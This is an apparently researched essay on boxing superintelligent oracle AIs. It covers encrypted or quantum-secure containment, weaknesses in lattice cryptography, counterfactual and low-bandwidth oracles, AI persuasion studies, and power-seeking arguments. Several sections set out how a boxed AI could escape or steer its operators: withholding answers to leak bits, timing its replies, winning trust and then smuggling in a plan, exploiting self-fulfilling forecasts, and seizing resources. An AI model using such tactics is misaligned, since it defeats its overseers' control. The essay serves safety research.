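Encryption would also make the computation much slower. In the discussion under his post, Christiano guessed that each operation of a modern processor would require about 300 encrypted operations, and hoped that a program would run "only a couple billion times slower" on dedicated hardware. A commenter pointed out that memory makes this worse. To hide which memory location a program reads, the machine has to process all of them each time, so 500 megabytes of memory could mean a slowdown of 500 million times. Christiano replied that some programming styles avoid much of this slowdown. Neural networks do too, because each artificial neuron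 uses the same connections on every run and the layout of the network can be public.

Christiano thought that people who took the problem seriously might get the slowdown to around 100 times. Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since then, but it still typically makes programs between a thousand and a million times slower, depending on the task and the hardware. At 100,000 times, a one-day computation would take about 274 years. More processors can shorten that if the work can be divided well among them, but a company that needs its largest data centre to run its best model could not run the same model in his box.

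Nobody has proved the encryption unconditionally secure. Gentry's security proofs are also reductions, which show that breaking the encryption would require solving some mathematical problem efficiently. Cryptographers assume the problem is hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it. That is reasonable evidence for most uses, but containing a superintelligence requires stronger evidence, because it might find an algorithm that no human has thought of.

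### Terrisse's plan for perfect secrecy

Lysandre Terrisse wanted a box that doesn't depend on any such assumption. After four months of work that began in September 2023, Terrisse described a plan that uses encryption with perfect secrecy. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about the message from data encrypted this way.

The classic example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a bit by adding a random key bit to it and counting 1 + 1 as 0. If the result is 1, the message could be 0 with key 1 or 1 with key 0. The two keys were equally likely, so an attacker who sees the result learns nothing about the message, however much computing power they have.

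Ordinary one-time pads don't allow general computing on the encrypted data. In 2013 Min Liang published a quantum version that does, and Terrisse's plan relies on it. According to Terrisse, programs would run at most three times slower, which is astonishingly fast compared with other homomorphic encryption. The plan needs several things:

- a quantum computer large enough to run the superintelligence
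- a translation of the AI's program into a quantum circuit, for which Terrisse chose a standard language called OpenQASM
- a proof of perfect secrecy that a computer has checked, because Terrisse doesn't trust proofs on paper against a superintelligence

The first requirement alone makes the plan impossible for now, because nobody has a quantum computer that could run even a modest language model. Terrisse had been learning quantum computing for only about a month and wrote that readers should not expect the box for a while.

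Another drawback of Liang's scheme is that running a program on the encrypted data requires the secret key, but Christiano's design must keep that key well away from the running machine. The slowdown may be small partly because the scheme gives up this separation.

Terrisse did not expect perfect secrecy to be enough to contain a superintelligence. During the Second World War, American forces used an encryption machine based on one-time pads, and a researcher discovered by chance that the machine gave off signals that revealed the messages. The proof of perfect secrecy covered the mathematics but not the hardware. Terrisse thought a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw in the finished box, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved it, but wanted to build it for the remaining 5% chance that it would hold. The box was meant to reduce the danger if somebody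 ran a superintelligence anyway, not to get work out of one.

### How safe are the hardness assumptions?

Most practical homomorphic encryption relies on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers, and the attacker receives many equations that involve them, each off by a small random amount. These errors seem to make finding the secret extremely hard, although school algebra would reveal it if the equations were exact. Cryptographers call LWE a lattice problem because solving it is like finding the point nearest to a given location in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions.

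LWE has two main types. In unstructured LWE, the numbers in the equations are independent and random. In structured LWE, which includes Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the numbers follow an algebraic pattern. This makes the encryption faster and more compact, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern. Designers of homomorphic encryption usually choose the structured type because homomorphic encryption is so slow.

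#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst cases of 3-SAT with n variables take at least 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. 3-SAT is a version of satisfiability in which every bracket contains at most three items. The new algorithm solves it in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that a refutation doesn't make P equal to NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

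The security of homomorphic encryption was never based on this hypothesis. But people can write a lattice problem as a large logic problem, so a faster method for solving logic problems can help with lattice problems too. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, mentions recent "slightly subexponential" attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation and run on ordinary computers.

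Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, works out one such attack on certain forms of Ring-LWE. (ChatGPT wrote the document, with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.) The attack is only slightly subexponential, because it divides the exponent by the square root of a logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of one million, this square root is only about 4, and the method also has a large fixed overhead. According to the document, the attack would beat existing ones only at astronomical sizes, so never in practice. The refutation therefore affects the lattice problems behind homomorphic encryption, but not in a way that anyone could use.

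A separate paper from September 2026, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE with some choices of error size and modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Its running time is 2 to a power proportional to n / ln ln n. The double logarithm grows very slowly, from about 1.9 for n = 1,000 to 2.6 for n = 1,000,000.

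#### Anthropic's lattice result

A result that Anthropic released on 30 November is more serious in theory. An internal version of Claude found a quantum algorithm for some Ring-LWE and Module-LWE problems. CIRG gives its running time, leaving aside smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k this grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that the two problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical (Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*). Aaronson later added that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of k, so much depends on whether someone can improve that part. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes this update alongside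 a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards.

Those standards are ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against their smallest versions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, while the standardised lattice schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024.

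Homomorphic encryption is probably more exposed to this attack than ML-KEM and ML-DSA are. CIRG notes that the attack gains its advantage as n grows, and that these two standards reach higher security levels by increasing k and leaving n at 256. Homomorphic schemes based on Ring-LWE usually keep k small and use a large n, often in the tens of thousands. This doesn't make the attack practical against them, since the attack would still need a large quantum computer. But an estimate for ML-KEM doesn't show that homomorphic encryption has the same security margin.

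Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no improved attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three papers Anthropic released support the security of lattice-based encryption. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure. Homomorphic encryption can also use unstructured lattices, but that makes an already slow method slower.

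#### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a different set of discoveries. Researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected methods, but wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

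This suggests that the mathematical problems behind homomorphic encryption are unaffected. ML-KEM relies on Module-LWE, a close relative of Ring-LWE, so a general weakness in such problems would be hard to reconcile with the statement. But the companies did not mention homomorphic encryption and are keeping the details secret, so outsiders can't check.

#### What a broken assumption would mean for the box

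In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. None of the published attacks would let anyone break a well-built homomorphic scheme today. But AI systems found several of them within a few months, and a contained superintelligence would be more capable than those systems.

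Ordinary users can replace encryption that turns out to be weak, and CIRG advises them to design systems that make this easy. But the operators of a boxed superintelligence might not find out about the weakness until after the AI had used it.

A broken assumption would remove the proof that the machine's heat and radiation carry no usable information, but it would not automatically let the AI out. To exploit the break, Hal would still have to control the encrypted numbers in the processor, which depend on keys and random choices that Hal never sees. The operators would then be relying on Hal's ignorance of its own hardware, as they would with an unencrypted machine.

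## Can a checked or very short answer still steer people?

A checked or very short answer can still steer people if the AI had more than one answer to choose from. One way to measure this influence is to count the outputs the AI could have produced.

If the restrictions allow N different outputs, the AI has log₂ N bits of freedom. A free choice between yes and no gives it one bit. Suppose the operators ask 30 yes-or-no questions and act on each answer before asking the next. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences of answers, so the AI can select one of about a billion courses of action. The operators may accept both options at every step without ever considering most of the combinations.

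A predetermined answer can take only one value, so it gives the AI zero bits of choice (log₂ 1 = 0). Thirty predetermined yes-or-no answers may still lead the operators down one of about a billion paths, but the questions, not the AI, determine which one.

### Shrinking the choice at random

Many useful questions have a lot of acceptable answers, and it can be hard to reword them to leave only one. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) suggests throwing most of the acceptable answers away at random. Let S be the number of answers that would satisfy the operators, and D the number of those that are dangerous because they would also serve some hidden aim of the AI. The operators pick a random hash function, a rule that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accept only answers assigned 0. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most D/m, while about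 S/m acceptable answers remain.

If S = 10¹², D = 1,000 and m = 10⁹ (invented figures), the chance that a dangerous output survives is at most one in a million. About 1,000 acceptable outputs remain, so the AI's freedom drops from 40 bits to 10.

Nobody knows the real values of S and D, and Fischer admits that it isn't clear how to choose m in practice. He expects a wide margin for error, because a plan for taking over the world is so hard to devise that very few outputs could contain one.

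The writer gwern disagreed in the comments. In gwern's example, an oracle planning a large computing project to cure cancer can use either of two respectable database programs, one of which tends to ship with insecure default settings. An AI that wanted outsiders to get hold of its code could choose the insecure program every time. The choice takes only one bit, and every plan would look normal. Another commenter replied that Fischer's filter doesn't let the AI set a detail of its choice, because if two plans survive, the AI can only pick between two random plans.

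That reply works only if harmful plans are rare. If half of all ordinary plans used the insecure program, two survivors picked at random would include at least one such plan three times out of four. The number of bits measures how many alternatives the AI can choose from, but not how much the choice matters.

Christiano described a related trick in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* Each random constraint rules out about half of the remaining solutions, so 20 constraints would reduce a million solutions to about one. The operators search for the right number of constraints by asking the AI whether any solution satisfies them all. He estimated that about 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion symbols long. But an AI that stays silent when it has a solution can mislead the operators about how many constraints to use. Fischer's method has the same weakness, since an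 operator who gets no answer may be tempted to lower m until a dangerous output gets through.

### Refusing to answer, and choosing when to answer

Even when a question allows only one answer, the AI may be able to decide when to give it. If people could see in which second of an hour the lamp came on, the AI could send almost 12 bits by choosing among 3,600 moments. This is fairly easy to prevent. In Christiano's scheme, the filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes. The 2022 post on IP-Oracles has a similar rule, under which a late answer counts as no answer.

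An AI that doesn't answer is much harder to deal with. Suppose engineers have eight designs for a power plant, listed in order of preference, and will build the first one that the AI proves meets their specification. All eight meet it. If the AI stays silent about the first five and proves the sixth, the engineers build the sixth. The AI has told them nothing false, but it has picked one design out of eight, which takes three bits.

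An AI could withhold answers so that its questioners ask different questions and gradually move towards a plan it prefers, which the 2022 post calls "strategic non-cooperation". The author considered this potentially fatal to the whole approach. Designers can't rule it out, because any real system will sometimes fail to solve a problem and so must be able to return no answer. Interactive proofs don't rule it out either, since they can't make the AI prove anything.

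Each question gives the AI up to one bit of this kind. A commenter on Fischer's post thought an AI might be able to conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". Delivering a kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions, far fewer than the roughly one million needed to extract a design a million digits long. Fischer thought the problem could be worse than a kilobyte if the AI used refusals to trick people into asking many more questions or relaxing the safety constraint too far.

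The 2022 post suggests two remedies. One is for people to use their control over which AIs to run. They can stop using an AI that they suspect of holding back, modify it, or compare several AIs on problems of different difficulty. If they stopped using an AI at its first refusal, then in a series of 1,000 questions it could choose only when to fall silent, if at all. That leaves 1,001 possibilities, or about 10 bits instead of 1,000. But the operators would also have to discard every AI that honestly got stuck. To tell whether an AI was stuck or holding back, they would need to know how hard each question was, and the post's author doubted that people could predict this reliably. Fischer adds that comparing AIs fails if all those above some level of ability independently settle on the same deceptive strategy.

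The other remedy is for people to commit in advance to what they will ask next after every possible series of responses. A refusal can then only move them to a branch they have already examined. The author worried that this would be a severe handicap if people couldn't work out such a strategy themselves. The plan would also take a lot of work to examine. If every response led to a different next question, a plan for 30 questions would have a billion endings, so in practice most of the branches would have to merge.

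The philosopher Toby Ord proposed resetting an oracle after every yes-or-no answer, so that it can't remember what it has already said. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined whether such an AI could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He concluded that it might be possible in principle but was unclear in practice. Much depends on how well the AI can hide that some of its answers are dishonest. A checker helps most here because it blocks false answers, so the only dishonesty left to detect is the AI staying silent when it has an answer.

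### An argument that yes or no is enough

*A Proof Against Oracle AI*, a LessWrong post by the user aiiixiii, argues that an oracle limited to yes and no could eventually get people to do anything. In the post's scenario, the oracle answers correctly for a long time to win its users' trust. Any plan can be written as a finite string of 0s and 1s, which users can recover by asking "is the first bit 1?" and so on for each bit. Once they trust the oracle, it can give them a plan that suits its own aims. They may carry it out without understanding it, because they can't see as far ahead as the oracle can.

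One commenter asked why anyone would request a string from the oracle one bit at a time. Another pointed out that people might do so on purpose, for example to get a long computer program from a machine limited to yes-or-no answers. The post on IP-Oracles recommends this method for extracting designs.

The argument shows that limiting each answer doesn't limit the whole series, but not that the oracle would choose the plan. If the questions allow only one design and a checker confirms every reply, the operators can receive a million bits without the oracle having chosen any of them. So the "proof" applies to oracles whose answers people take on trust. If the answers are checked, the oracle has to steer people through refusals, which carry information more slowly and which people are more likely to notice.

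### Two oracles that don't need a proof

Proofs don't help with questions such as what a company will earn next year. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs for such questions. Both assume that the box is perfect, so that the AI can affect the world only through its answers.

The formal model is a very simple Markov decision process, a standard way of describing an agent that chooses actions and receives rewards. The oracle hears a question and chooses one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode. The output e is a message that leads people to release the oracle, and it earns the highest possible reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't specify what e would look like. They assume that such a message exists and that the oracle can find it, so in the basic model the oracle always chooses e.

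#### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure", which means people never see the answer. An automatic system later scores the answer's accuracy against what actually happens, and that score determines the reward. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading its answer.

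Let F be the quantity to predict and o the oracle's answer, and let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

R = −I · (F − o)²,

which penalises the oracle by the square of its error. The best answer under this rule is the expected value of F in the case where nobody reads the prediction.

Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time and a company will make a profit of 6 if no forecast appears. An answer of 6 has an expected reward of 0, while an answer of 8 has −0.01 × 2² = −0.04. A manipulative message would work only if people read it, and in that case the reward is zero whatever happens afterwards. In the other 1% of cases, the scoring system treats the message as a bad forecast. The oracle therefore does best by answering 6 and gains nothing from manipulating readers.

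This relies on several assumptions. The oracle must optimize only for its reward in the current episode, and it must not be able to deceive the automatic scoring system. The event it predicts must also occur and be measurable when there is an erasure. For example, if doctors ask whether a treatment works, they have to test it even when they never see the oracle's prediction. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

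*Oracle paper*, a forum post on this research, likens the task to a cryptography problem in which Alice wants her oracle to answer her questions without giving key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. One reader objected that the proposal assumes the AI will cooperate. The reply was that people define the oracle's reward, so they can define it to cover a single episode and train the oracle on it. But a trained system might not pursue only that reward, and then the counterfactual design would offer little protection, because it doesn't limit the length or content of the answer.

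#### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a short list, which its makers have checked so that no entry could lead to the oracle's release. It can't send an answer that isn't on the list, even if it would prefer to. If the list has 32 entries, its choice can convey up to five bits of information.

Here people read every answer and then reward the oracle according to what happens. If L is a list of companies and the question is which share price will do best over the next week, one possible reward is

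R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

This also works for questions whose answers are hard to judge. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random. They would then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

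The main assumption is that every entry on the list is safe. This is plausible for the words "yes" and "no", but less so once people attach decisions to them. In Arbital's dialogue, the list for Alice's question about two policies has only two entries, and one of them might be a disaster.

The design also requires the makers to finish each question before starting the next. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before running the second, there is no problem. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a ten-bit message that gets them both released. Each half would be on the list of safe messages, but the makers would not have checked the 1,024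 combinations.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The counterfactual oracle also deals with a subtler kind of influence, in which a forecast changes what it predicts. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the shares and push the price up.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned its normal profit. Otherwise it earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle had predicted. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the resulting profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × the forecast:

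| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The network learned only from erasures, so it learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read the forecasts, but not when people did. This design produces a forecast that is accurate for a world in which nobody has seen it, so people who read it have to work out for themselves what will happen now that they have.

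An oracle rewarded for being right about the real world would answer 10.5. That answer would be perfectly accurate and would also raise the company's profit by 75%. In this example, only one forecast comes true when published. If several would, such as "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail", an oracle could choose among them, and whichever it chose would pass a later accuracy check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where the oracle makes an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

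Later researchers have studied such forecasts without assuming a hostile forecaster. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues called them performative predictions. They showed that a model repeatedly retrained on the results of its own predictions will, under certain conditions, settle on predictions that fit the results they produce. In the table's example, an engineer who saw a profit of 7.8 and corrected the forecast to match would next see 8.88, and further corrections would approach 10.5 even though no one had aimed for it. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that ordinary scoring rules for accuracy don't generally reward honest forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome. The forecaster can score better by making the outcome easier to predict, even if the forecast is slightly wrong. For questions with two outcomes, they could design rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast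 as close as they liked to an honest one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible in general for three or more outcomes.

A theorem is safe from all this, since nothing that people do after the lamp lights can affect whether a proof exists.

### What persuasion experiments show

Much of the worry about oracles is that they might talk people into things. The best-known evidence comes from AI-box games, the role-playing experiments that Chalmers cited, in which one player is the AI and another, the gatekeeper, guards the box. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the AI player's success rate surprisingly high in a footnote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the game famous in 2002, reported winning three of his first five games.

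These games are weak evidence because few have been played, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and people choose whether to report a result. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what worked. The games suggest that a couple of hours of typed conversation with a determined human can change the minds of some people who were sure they would refuse.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about real AI systems. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, comparing several leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points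 compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a test with real money, people who could give part of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI than after a neutral chat, compared with about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

The most useful result for designing oracles comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who limited the length and speed of the AI's messages. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When they limited it to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and this number predicted persuasion very well across the different groups of persuaders. Restricting the channel reduced the AI's influence, but the restricted AI still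 shifted opinions by nearly ten points. It could also still send a lot of information. Six messages of 55 words contain some 2,000 characters, or very roughly 2,000 bits if English carries about one bit per letter, as the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This is usually a reason to check facts, but it also suggests that checking them wouldn't remove the AI's influence. An AI restricted to true statements could still choose which ones to make.

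Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to hidden influence. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it and then divided them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support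 by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect.

The hidden persuader mostly lacked opportunities. Across 92,308 sessions, basic income never came up for 40% of users, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. An AI that can't choose the subject is at a serious disadvantage, and people choose every subject on the sealed machine. But this chatbot was also told to mention basic income only in passing, and at most once per session, and it was nowhere near superintelligent. The experiment therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a more capable system could do with the same number of opportunities.

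These experiments show that current AI systems can change minds when they are free to argue, which is strong evidence against letting a superintelligence write prose for its operators. None of them tested one-bit answers, so they provide almost no evidence about an AI that can only answer with a lamp. A lamp makes no claims, so it can't persuade in the way that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. But the AI may not need to persuade people to influence them. The engineers with eight power plant designs had already decided to build the first one that got a yes, so the AI influenced what they built without changing their opinions.

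### True answers that are dangerous to know

An answer can still do harm even if it is true, the question allows no other, and the AI has no control over whether or when the answer appears. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for risks that come from spreading true information.

The question put to the AI may leave out something important. Christiano pointed out that removing the AI's influence doesn't help if a typical solution is disastrous. He imagined that nearly all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case the operators would get a typical cure that met every condition they had written down and was still deadly. In gwern's less dramatic example, an oracle with no hidden aims produces a plan for curing cancer that doesn't mention changing a default password, because the password has nothing to do with cancer. Outsiders then find the unprotected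 data and copy the oracle. Fischer replied that this kind of carelessness is much easier to guard against than a superintelligent opponent, for instance by keeping the oracle off the machine that carries out the plan. That seems right for passwords, but less so for side effects nobody has thought of.

Other answers are dangerous even when people asked exactly the question they meant to ask. The 2022 post lists finding software vulnerabilities and breaking cryptographic systems among the things that checked answers could clearly do. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the details of the weaknesses that their models found in internet cryptography, because correct details could help attackers. A single bit can also be dangerous. If the lamp confirmed that a fast method exists for breaking a widely used cipher, burning the proof would keep the method secret, but everyone who heard the result would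 know that the method was worth looking for.

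## Would such a system have a reason to interfere?

A system has a reason to interfere if it chooses its outputs for their effects on the world and more control over the world would help it. A system that only works out an answer may have no such reason, however capable it is. Researchers have suggested several ways to build a system without this motive, but nobody knows how to confirm that training has produced such a system.

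Most of the designs described so far are meant to deprive a hostile AI of the means to do harm. Removing the motive would be safer, because a flaw in the containment matters less if the AI has no reason to exploit it.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

The usual example comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Someone tells an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI seizes the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. It takes electricity and raw materials that people are using because it needs them, not because it is hostile to people.

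Minsky's remark is known mainly from other people's accounts. The AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits him with the version about the Riemann hypothesis. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, said that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal. Minsky compared this to an infant taking on the enormous task of learning a language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

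Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In his version, the AI turns the solar system into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky thought a properly designed AI would avoid this. It would look for a proof only because somebody had asked for one, so killing that person would defeat the purpose. The catastrophe happens if the builders make the proof the AI's final goal, a design Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". The AI then has no reason to care that someone is waiting for the answer, or that this person would not want it if getting it meant killing six billion people.

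Nick Bostrom used the same example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to show that even a goal with a definite end point can create an unlimited demand for resources. An AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it can always use more computers to check.

This weakens an exception that Yudkowsky had pointed out. He argued that an AI has no use for its own survival once it has achieved a "once-off goal", one that no later event can undo. A proof seems to be a good example, because once the AI has found one, nothing can make it unfound. But the exception doesn't apply while the AI is still searching, and on Bostrom's argument the AI may never regard the search as over. (The computer-checked proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in 2026 cost nobody the solar system, but the argument is about much more capable systems with much more freedom to act.)

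### The argument from instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Some instrumental goals help with almost any other goal. A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) summarise the general claim, which they credit to Steve Omohundro, that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals.

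Applied to a boxed AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI chooses its outputs according to the results it expects them to have in the world.
2. More computing power, more time or protection from interruption would improve those results.
3. The AI can find some way to get these things, either through its answer or through side effects of the computation.
4. Nothing else the AI cares about outweighs the benefit.

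If all four premises are true, the AI will try to escape or gain control of its surroundings. Yudkowsky hoped to make the fourth false by giving the AI good values. Sealed rooms, encryption and deterministic sandboxes are attempts to make the third false, which is hard to guarantee against an AI smarter than the builders.

The first premise fails for ordinary software. A SAT solver may search through billions of combinations, but it makes its choices, such as which variable to try next, by applying a rule to the formula. It doesn't predict how those choices will affect the computer room, so a faster SAT solver has no more reason to seize a power station than a slow one. It is an open question whether a system could solve very hard problems and still work like this.

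### A goal about an abstract object

Suppose the AI does have a goal, but one about a mathematical object instead of the machine it runs on. Let V be the checker considered as a mathematical function, so that V(x) = 1 if the string of symbols x is a valid proof of the chosen theorem and V(x) = 0 if it isn't. The AI could then be doing either of two things:

- choosing the action a that maximises P(the machine prints a valid proof | a)
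- looking for a string x for which V(x) = 1.

Minsky's AI searches over actions, and seizing a power station is an action that raises the probability that it will eventually print a proof. When a system searches only over strings, a string that describes how to seize a power station scores 0, because it isn't a proof of the theorem. The score also doesn't depend on who reads the string, what computer found it or what happens afterwards.

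In 2018 Alex Mennen drew a similar distinction for an AI with a goal in a toy world on a computer. One can think of the AI as a physical program trying to put a physical computer into a certain state, or as an abstract process trying to get a certain result in another abstract process. Only in the first case would the world outside the computer be useful to the AI.

An abstract goal doesn't remove all risk. Every valid proof scores 1, including one that encodes a threat to the reader, so this goal gives the AI no reason to avoid or prefer such a proof.

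The larger difficulty is telling the two kinds of AI apart. During training, the machine prints a valid proof whenever the AI finds one, so both kinds get the same scores. They behave differently only when the AI has a chance to improve its prospects some other way, and by then it may be too late to learn which kind it is.

Giving the AI a physical goal that mentions isolation doesn't work as well. *AI that doesn't want to get out*, a forum post, proposes giving an AI a week, a supply of energy and ten thousand cubic metres of space in which to find a cure for AIDS. The AI must leave the rest of the world as it would have been "if you spent this week in another universe". One commenter objected that any object with mass attracts every other object, so the instruction amounts to telling the AI not to exist. The post allows waste heat, but the commenter noted that setting off a nuclear warhead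 could count as emitting waste heat and radiation. V(x) avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the physical world.

### Processing confined to the problem's own universe

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested a condition on how a system thinks, whatever its goal, which he calls within-universe processing. No step of the system's computation may happen because of consequences that the system expects that step to have in the real world, meaning everything except later steps of the same computation. The condition applies to every processor instruction in a run.

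Suppose one of the numbers in a trained neural network is 1.2345. It might have that value because the best-scoring network happens to have it there. It might also have that value as part of a strategy for exploiting a fault in the computer's chips, in which case the number would have been different if the chips had been made differently. Both explanations can be true at once, but a network meets Byrnes's condition only if the second is false.

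David Dalrymple recommended a different kind of isolation, which would keep facts about the outside world away from the AI. Byrnes's system might know a great deal about electronics from its training data, but it would never apply that knowledge to the effects of its own processing.

Byrnes was thinking mainly of systems that learn to predict data already recorded, which their predictions can't change. He was fairly confident that a system that met the condition would not be frightening, but he called it a low-confidence hunch that ordinary training would produce one. He based the hunch on the fact that nothing in such training rewards a system for considering the effects of its own processing.

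A critic replied that training can produce a tendency without rewarding it. If the simplest network that predicts the data well also plans for real-world results, training may produce that network because it is simple. Byrnes agreed that this was plausible for a robot that runs a factory, which has to plan ahead in the real world to do its job. The simplest successful design might combine that ability with some simple and unwanted goal. But predicting recorded data doesn't require planning in the real world, and Byrnes expected that leaving it out would make the network simpler. The critic thought that the ability to plan might arise without making the network more complex, because prediction already requires abilities such as modelling the world and searching for good strategies. Byrnes doubted this but wasn't very sure.

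A theorem prover complicates both views. It doesn't need to know anything about the real world, which supports Byrnes. But it has to plan, for example by deciding which intermediate results to prove first, so it would have the ability that worried the critic. If it had learned only mathematics, it would have nothing in the real world to plan about. But Claude, which Alpöge used for the 2026 proof, had learned from human writing on almost every subject.

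### BoMAI, an agent with a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), chooses its actions for their results, but power outside its room would not help it get more reward. It is "myopic" because it pursues only rewards in the current episode, a session of limited length.

#### The setup

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

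BoMAI therefore cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for that episode are fixed. If BoMAI persuaded the operator to go out and build computers, they would come too late to increase its reward for that episode. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep working on its task even if it were omniscient and knew how to take over the world. In terms of the four premises, outside power no longer improves the results the AI is trying to achieve.

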